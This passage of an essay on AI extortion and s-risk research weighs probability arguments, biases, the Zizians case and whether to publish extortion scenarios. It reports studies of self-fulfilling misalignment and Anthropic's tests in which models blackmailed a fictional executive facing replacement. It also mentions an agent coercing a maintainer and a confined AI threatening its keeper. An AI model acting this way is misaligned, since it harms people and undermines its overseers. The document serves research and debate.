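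This is a reasonable defence of taking s-risks seriously as a group, but parts of it are weaker than they look. A larger population makes a disaster worse without making it more likely. The routes may also share conditions, which would lower the chance that at least one of them happens. If ten routes each have a 1% chance and are independent, that chance is almost 10%. But if all ten depend on a shared condition that has a 2% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance, every route still has a 1% chance but the chance of at least one is just under 2%. AI extortion scenarios probably share conditions, such as the existence of AIs that can commit themselves to threats.

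The argument also concerns the chance of a disaster, while a researcher choosing a project needs to know the chance that the project will prevent one. If AI extortion has a 1% chance of becoming a serious problem, and a project would then have one chance in 1,000 of preventing it, the project has one chance in 100,000 of mattering. This is not absurdly small, since people fasten their seat belts for short journeys that are much less likely to kill them. But fastening a seat belt takes a second and its benefits are known from accident statistics, while the research may take years and both of its probabilities are guesses.

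The economist Robin Hanson answered the mugger differently. He proposed that the more people someone claims they can affect, the less likely the claim is to be true. A strict version of this rule would count heavily against the idea that a few dozen researchers could spare an astronomical number of victims. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who applied it would have to deny they could affect so many others even when the evidence was overwhelming.

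Researchers can avoid the worst of the problem by settling on an estimate of the harm before they argue about its probability. Someone who answers every doubt about the probability by adding more victims has started to reason like Pascal in "Pascal's Mugging", who hands over his wallet because the promised payoff is large enough to outweigh his doubts.

### The temptation to look away

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the more common mistake is to underrate these risks, which it blames on optimism bias and wishful thinking. It adds that work against extinction appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families, while s-risks often concern distant or unusual minds that attract less sympathy. It also says some notable effective altruists privately estimated that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, an estimate the Center considers far too confident.

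Neil Weinstein (1980) found that students thought good things, such as owning a home, were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad things, such as a heart attack, were less likely. Psychologists have repeated this result many times. But Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) showed that studies of this kind can make people look optimistic when they aren't. If 5% of people will get a disease, the other 95% would be right to call their own risk below average if they knew the future. When a misfortune is rare, even partial knowledge of the future can make a group of accurate people look optimistic.

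Wishful thinking has proved harder to demonstrate than most people expect. *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995) reports a series of experiments in which Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for it and mostly failed to find it. Most of this research also concerns people's own lives or small prizes. Someone can be optimistic about their own health but pessimistic about civilisation, so the experiments give only weak support to the Center's diagnosis.

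In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks. AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The specialists' estimate may have been higher because they had spent too long imagining disaster, or because they understood AI better. People who were already worried about AI were also more likely to become specialists.

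Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups were too sceptical, the superforecasters more so. This is evidence about forecasting AI progress and not directly about extortion, but it is a reason not to assume that people who don't work on a subject judge it better than those who do.

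Selection will affect extortion research at least as strongly. If 100 people look into the subject and the ten who find it most alarming stay, those ten will probably agree that it is alarming, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Better evidence would come from asking the 90 who left, or from having capable outsiders read the arguments and give their own estimates.

### What detached language leaves out

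Dry language may help researchers avoid some of the effects of vivid imagination, but it can distort judgement in another way, which the sociologist Carol Cohn described in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). In 1984 she attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons, then spent a year observing strategists at a university centre for defence technology and arms control.

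The strategists spoke of "clean bombs" and "collateral damage". When Cohn asked questions in ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant, so she learned their vocabulary. She came to enjoy using it, and found that it made nuclear war less frightening. But she could no longer express some of her own concerns. The vocabulary had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability".

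Cohn's most telling example is an analysis in which one country launches a nuclear attack and ends up "worse off" than the country it has devastated, because it has used up more of its missiles than it has destroyed. The analysis counted missiles and left out the dead. Cohn had trouble following it until she realised that the strategists' language was about weapons, not people.

A payoff table can leave people out in the same way. Most models of extortion have a column for the extorter and one for the target, so the suffering of any third party counts only as far as the target cares about it. Suppose an AI threatens to make simulated minds suffer because it wrongly believes that its target cares about them:

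| What happens | Extorter | Target | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target pays | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Target refuses, extorter follows through | −5 | 0 | −1,000 |

Without the last column, which covers the victims, refusing looks almost harmless because the target loses nothing and the extorter loses five units. A researcher looking for dangerous situations might overlook this one. Including the column corrects that mistake without describing what the victims go through.

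Cohn was one observer at one centre, and she did not test whether the strategists' advice was worse than that of people who spoke more plainly. Her work is good evidence of what a specialised vocabulary can hide, but much weaker evidence of how often that leads to bad decisions.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had defended detachment 25 years earlier in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). When critics complained of icy rationality, he wanted to ask them, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He thought that refusing to analyse nuclear war did not make it less likely, and that somebody had to study it as coolly as doctors study disease.

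Detached analysis did produce some safeguards. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorisation, and recommended measures including locks on the weapons. Such locks later became standard. The analysts needed to think calmly about dreadful events to see where a lock would help, and to remember that the purpose was to keep people alive.

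This suggests a use for the repulsion that Goetz thought people should heed. A team could do its modelling in dry terms, then have someone restate the conclusion in plain English before the team gives advice. If "accept a higher rate of follow-through" becomes "let more of the victims suffer", the team may want to re-examine its reasons.

### The Zizians

The most extreme case in discussions of dangerous ideas about AI is the Zizians, a loose group from the fringes of the rationalist movement that grew up around LessWrong. Authorities link the group to six deaths and describe Ziz LaSota, after whom it is named, as its leader. According to her lawyers, LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026).

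| Deaths | What prosecutors allege | Defendants' position |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group (California, November 2022) | Two tenants attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot Borhanian in self-defence | Awaiting trial |
| Richard and Rita Zajko (Pennsylvania, December 2022) | Their daughter Michelle and others killed them | She denies any involvement |
| Curtis Lind (California, January 2025) | Maximilian Snyder stabbed him to stop him testifying about the 2022 attack | Pleaded not guilty |
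| David Maland, a border agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group (Vermont, January 2025) | Teresa Youngblut shot Maland after a traffic stop; Bauckholt died in the same shootout | Pleaded not guilty |

These are allegations, and news reports up to mid-November 2026 describe charges, pleas and pretrial hearings but no conviction for any of the killings. Youngblut could face the death penalty, and in September her judge was still pressing both sides over the exchange of evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Her lawyer disputes the official story and told the court in July that there were reasons to doubt officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). The charges against LaSota in these reports do not include murder. She will represent herself in a federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self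 in Maryland federal prosecution*).

Ideas about AI clearly mattered to the group. Evan Ratliff's 2025 account in *Wired* links its members to apocalyptic scenarios including Roko's basilisk, and they reportedly believed timeless decision theory required them to resist, without compromise, anything they considered wrong. That goes much further than the advice to refuse blackmail, which gives no one a reason to attack anybody. A rule of never backing down can turn a quarrel over rent into a fight.

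But the alleged crimes have little to do with AI. *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) describes the group as sharing a mission to stop AI, yet the dead were a landlord, a married couple, a border agent and two of the group's own associates. Prosecutors say Snyder wanted to silence a witness, a familiar motive for murder (Hopkins, 2025). The defendants also share personal ties as well as beliefs. Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence two months before the killings they are accused of, according to Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected*.

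Isolation may explain the violence better than the group's ideas do. Members lived together on boats and later in trailers and box trucks, and friends of Youngblut and Bauckholt say the two cut off contact before the shootout. Some members also experimented with a form of sleep deprivation. Thousands of people have read about the basilisk and decision theory without living like this, and without any known violence. But journalists learned most of these details after the deaths, when they were looking for explanations. The group's beliefs may also have helped isolate it.

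There is less evidence of earlier mental illness. A judge granted a request from LaSota's lawyers for a competency evaluation in 2026, and Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reports that another judge suspended proceedings against one of the tenants. Competency hearings determine whether a defendant can understand the case and take part in it now, not what their state of mind was years earlier or whether an illness came before the ideas.

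One group is too little evidence to establish how often ideas like these lead to violence. Suppose a dozen people were involved. If 10,000 people had thought seriously about the same ideas, that would be about one in 800, and if a million had, about one in 80,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, how many of the dozen would have become violent anyway, or whether any of them studied extortion the way alignment researchers do.

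## Whether the scenarios should be written down and shared

A researcher who works out how an AI might extort someone can keep the result private, show it to a few colleagues, or publish it, though publication is very hard to undo.

### Would an AI learn anything?

Some people worry that discussing threats of astronomical suffering might give a future superintelligence the idea of making them. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argues that staying silent wouldn't help because the idea is so obvious. People threatened one another with eternal torment thousands of years ago, and drug cartels threaten to torture their enemies' families today. A superintelligence would also have read everything already on the internet about the subject.

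The post's author adds that an extorter would usually have better options. Anyone prepared to torture simulated minds could instead threaten your family, job or funding, and even philosophers respond to such threats. The author also thinks a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem, and doesn't want the future to depend on a few researchers' judgement.

These arguments are stronger for the general idea than for its details. Everybody knows that threatening what a victim cares about most is effective. But if a paper ranked 50 threats by how often a particular AI system gave in to them, even an unintelligent extorter could use the list. The argument about ordinary threats also assumes a human victim. A compassionate AI has no family or career, and its concern for other minds might be its main weakness.

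Sharing these scenarios can also protect people. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagines a confined AI that threatens to simulate and torture its keeper unless the keeper lets it out. A keeper hearing this for the first time might panic and obey, but one who already knew the argument and the replies to it would be harder to frighten.

Some defences work only if others know about them. An extorter will not target a surrogate goal it has never heard of, and two AIs cannot use the same bargaining rule unless both know it. But a list of one system's weaknesses mostly helps extorters until the developers fix those weaknesses. Researchers could therefore publish general defences and report specific weaknesses privately to developers first, as security researchers often do with software.

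### Who gets to decide?

One reader of *ASI Already Knows About Torture* thought its arguments had merit but was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm. The reader mainly objected to the decision to post it. Publicly arguing for treating a possible hazard more casually is itself a unilateral act, because it draws attention to the subject whether or not others agree. The reader suggested withdrawing the post until the author had discussed it privately with more worried people and considered the unilateralist's curse.

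The unilateralist's curse affects groups in which any one member can act for everyone. Suppose ten researchers each consider publishing a paper that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can publish it, there is a 65% chance that somebody will.

The same reader suspected that public debate favours openness, because people usually have to discuss a piece of information to explain why it is dangerous, so those who are most worried stay out of it. The author replied that a number of people consulted privately had not raised a convincing objection, and invited others to post theirs, though the most worried readers could hardly do so.

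A dispute about game theory ran into the same difficulty. When Dawn Drescher described s-risk work as largely writing open-source simulations and papers, a commenter replied that such research could do good but seemed very dangerous, especially if it involved publishing source code. The commenter thought nobody should do it unilaterally, and Drescher agreed. The commenter hadn't explained the danger, so another reader asked what it was. When people withhold their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they have good ones.

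One plausible reason is that code for finding the commitments that make an opponent give in would be as useful to an extorter as to a defender. Drescher also wondered what would happen if unpublished research ended up in one AI's training data anyway. The research might help that AI avoid coordination failures, but the AI would still have to deal with others that had not been trained on it.

People worried about a paper could explain their objections in confidence to someone both sides trust, who would then report only whether the objections were convincing. Without this review, an unexplained warning could block any paper indefinitely.

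### Can text about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Publication might change how AI systems behave as well as what they know. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict an enormous body of text. TurnTrout (2025) argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself. The idea is that a model told to act as an AI draws on the descriptions of AIs it has read, many of which describe villains. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

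TurnTrout is the username of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical". He wants developers to change how they train AI, and does not want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions. He doubts that self-censorship would remove enough text to make a difference.

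*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first version was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they removed most of the material about AI, which made up about 9% of the text. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1% of invented news stories, research papers, film plots and other documents. These showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well in them for the other.

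The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action:

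| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing AI material helped, but adding stories about well-behaved AIs helped much more. Many of those stories describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so a model may benefit from training on stories about temptation if the AI in the story resists. The extra documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect, and only on questions about the situations they covered.

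Developers normally follow pretraining with further training to make a model helpful and safe. After identical further training, the version pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs still did best, but the version given extra documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one given only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. The improvements from further training may not last, however. According to a summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, training the models on additional harmless material pushed them back towards their earlier behaviour. Pretraining was also too expensive to repeat, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

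In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested some of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The documents still had the expected effects on the original questions, but the effects were smaller. When the models worked as agents on more realistic tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

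In one test, OpenAI checked whether a model would blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, but the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to both models, however the AIs in them behaved. The models may also have become better at recognising a test.

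AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to people who said that the group's scenario of an AI catastrophe might help to cause one. The group accepts that the effect can happen, but thinks it usually needs extremely prominent text and little or no corrective training afterwards. In an experiment it discusses, a model's tendency to cheat on tasks fell sharply after every kind of further training that addressed the model's behaviour. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though OpenAI's results also support it.

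### Models that blackmailed a fictional executive

AI models have already attempted ordinary extortion in tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes experiments in which 16 models from several companies each played Alex, an AI that manages a fictional company's email. In the blackmail scenario, Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and plans to replace Alex that day. In the main version, Alex has instructions to serve American interests, and its replacement has the opposite aim.

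The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the only way out, though they never told the models to blackmail Kyle. Colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to its prompt raised its rate to 12%. When nothing threatened Alex and its goals did not conflict with the company's, none of the models misbehaved.

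In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". The company knew of no similar behaviour outside tests at the time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent working on its own has since published a personal attack on a software maintainer to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected.

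A concrete scenario can persuade people whom a payoff table would not. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the purpose of the blackmail exercise was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). The scenario achieved this by having an AI threaten to reveal one man's embarrassing secret, so researchers who want to explain AI extortion to a government may not need anything more disturbing.

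In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues say they think gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover using tools such as email. They think Claude treated its instructions in the blackmail test as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

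Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. But this doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the blackmail. To test that directly, Anthropic would have had to pretrain Claude without those stories and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

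Some news coverage claimed more than the evidence supports. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and says that, on one reading, this is the simplest possible explanation. Silicon Canals corrected an article in October 2026 because it had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. A footnote described by Silicon Canals makes an exception for Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was below 1%, and says that later models' pretraining data may have included information about the test. Publishing the scenario has made later results harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models pretrained before Anthropic published the test. Extortion researchers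 have the same reason to keep some test scenarios private, even harmless ones.

### What this says about worse threats

These experiments provide very little evidence about s-risks or acausal extortion. Their blackmail tests involved ordinary threats, and the researchers did not examine whether reading technical papers about extortion makes a model more likely to extort.

Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens of text on badly behaved AIs during pretraining, and this had only a modest effect. If researchers had published 1,000 papers on AI extortion, each 5,000 tokens long, that would be five million tokens, a thousandth as much.

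A small amount of text could affect what an AI knows more than it affects the AI's character. A single paper might, for example, contain the only description of a particular system's weaknesses. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter some technical material from training data, such as explanations of how they monitor a model's reasoning. Developers could also filter out a ranked list of threats, so that people could read the paper without every new model learning from it. But this would require every developer to cooperate, and an AI could still find the paper by searching the web.

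If imitation turned out to be a serious problem, it would weaken one common reassurance about acausal extortion, which is that an AI gains nothing by punishing people who could not predict it and so has no reason to do it. An AI that copied vengeful AIs from its training text might punish people anyway. But it would have no particular reason to choose people who had thought carefully about extortion, and the best protection would be better training.

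### What the LessWrong ban did

The best-known attempt to suppress one of these scenarios went badly. After Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, LessWrong banned discussion of it for several years. Members had rejected the argument almost immediately, but the ban gave them little chance to say so. Outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and parts of old discussions, which helped spread the impression that the forum's members were terrified.

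Bensinger thinks other websites then copied the mistaken fundraising story from one another without ever naming anyone who had used the argument that way. He calls Yudkowsky's approach a bad strategy whether or not the argument was dangerous. A loud public scolding was the wrong response if somebody might have turned the argument into a real hazard, and if nobody could, the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully. Yudkowsky later said he had been very foolish to shout at Roko.

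Commenters on Bensinger's post took this as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes it famous. One pointed out that successful censorship goes unnoticed. Moderators on Reddit can remove a comment without telling the person who wrote it. According to this commenter, a program deleted every post about Tesla from a large technology forum for over a year before anyone noticed, and one user posted for three years without realising that nobody else could see the posts. A sceptic replied that such extreme cases are weak evidence about typical ones, and that active users would soon become suspicious.

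The commenter's main point holds even if the examples are unusual. If moderators quietly deleted 100 dangerous posts and one deletion caused an uproar, outsiders would hear about that one and might conclude that secrecy always fails. The LessWrong ban therefore can't show how often suppression works, though it does show the danger of conspicuously suppressing a post that people have already read. Quiet removal would have attracted less attention, but would also have left those readers without a rebuttal.

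Another commenter thought that tedium often protects dangerous technical knowledge, because specialists put it deep inside textbooks that few people can follow. Dry writing might similarly keep casual readers away from extortion research, but it would not stop an AI, which can read dull papers as easily as exciting ones.

### Secrecy inside organisations

Organisations can instead decide who may see a piece of work before anyone publishes it. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is an unusually detailed example from an AI alignment company. It applies only to research that could make AI more capable, but a group studying extortion could adapt it.

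| Level | Who may know |
|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list |
| Private | Members of specified groups |
| Public | Anyone |

People outside a secret project should not learn what it is about or, ideally, how many secret projects exist. The chief executive acts as coordinator and has access to all of them. Staff share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, and anyone who leaks it on purpose loses their job. If someone asks directly, though, staff should be open about following a secrecy policy.

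The policy makes it much easier to start a secret project than to publish the results. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. To make private work public, every member of the project must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This guards against the unilateralist's curse, but it also lets any one member keep harmless work secret. If ten members each have a 90% chance of agreeing to publish a harmless paper, and they decide independently, all ten will agree only 35% of the time.

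Each organisation could write its own rules, but some researchers have wanted a shared policy. In a LessWrong discussion, one alignment researcher called for a public debate among colleagues about what they should withhold. A commenter objected that the wider AI community should take part because the rules would affect it. The researcher replied that this was the community they wanted to withhold things from. A third person suggested starting with a list of trusted people willing to give confidential advice. Such a list would help a researcher worried about a single paper, without requiring everyone to agree on a policy first.

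### What biosecurity has learned

Biosecurity researchers, who try to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, have much more experience of this problem. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western scientific publications. The group set up a basic laboratory but never carried out an anthrax attack. Extortion research has no comparable case, although nobody would hear about a threat that secrecy had prevented.

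The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to see. People working on biosecurity in the effective altruism movement have complained that even senior colleagues disagree about what is dangerous to share, and can't always explain their decisions without revealing sensitive information. Newcomers end up deferring to them and concentrating on a few approved ideas. One researcher was tired of being asked whether they would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light. A professor sympathetic to the movement did not understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

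Mistakes in extortion research are especially likely to go unnoticed because so few people do it. Suppose each reader has an independent 5% chance of noticing a mistake in a model. The chance that at least one reader notices it is 23% with five readers and over 99% with 100. A mistake in secret work could also spread further than usual, because colleagues who know only the conclusions may build on them without being able to check them.

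A biosecurity funder pointed out that danger is only one reason for the field's lack of openness. Writing things up takes time, and organisations worry about donors and bad publicity. Those may be good reasons not to publish, but calling them information hazards makes them harder to question.

The RAND framework is designed to avoid delaying most work. Researchers first say whether a project is likely to produce hazardous information. If they say it isn't, they can skip the rest of the first form. They reassess the project after it begins and again when it ends. For riskier work, an independent group can help decide whether to publish, leave out some methods or data, or, in rare cases, stop the project.

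A small team studying extortion could begin by asking what a paper would let an extorter do that was impossible or much harder before. A proof that a bargaining rule ignores threats would probably be safe to publish immediately. If the paper also listed the threats that work best against a current AI system, the team could publish the proof, send the list to the system's developers, and set a date for an outsider to review whether the list still needs to be secret.
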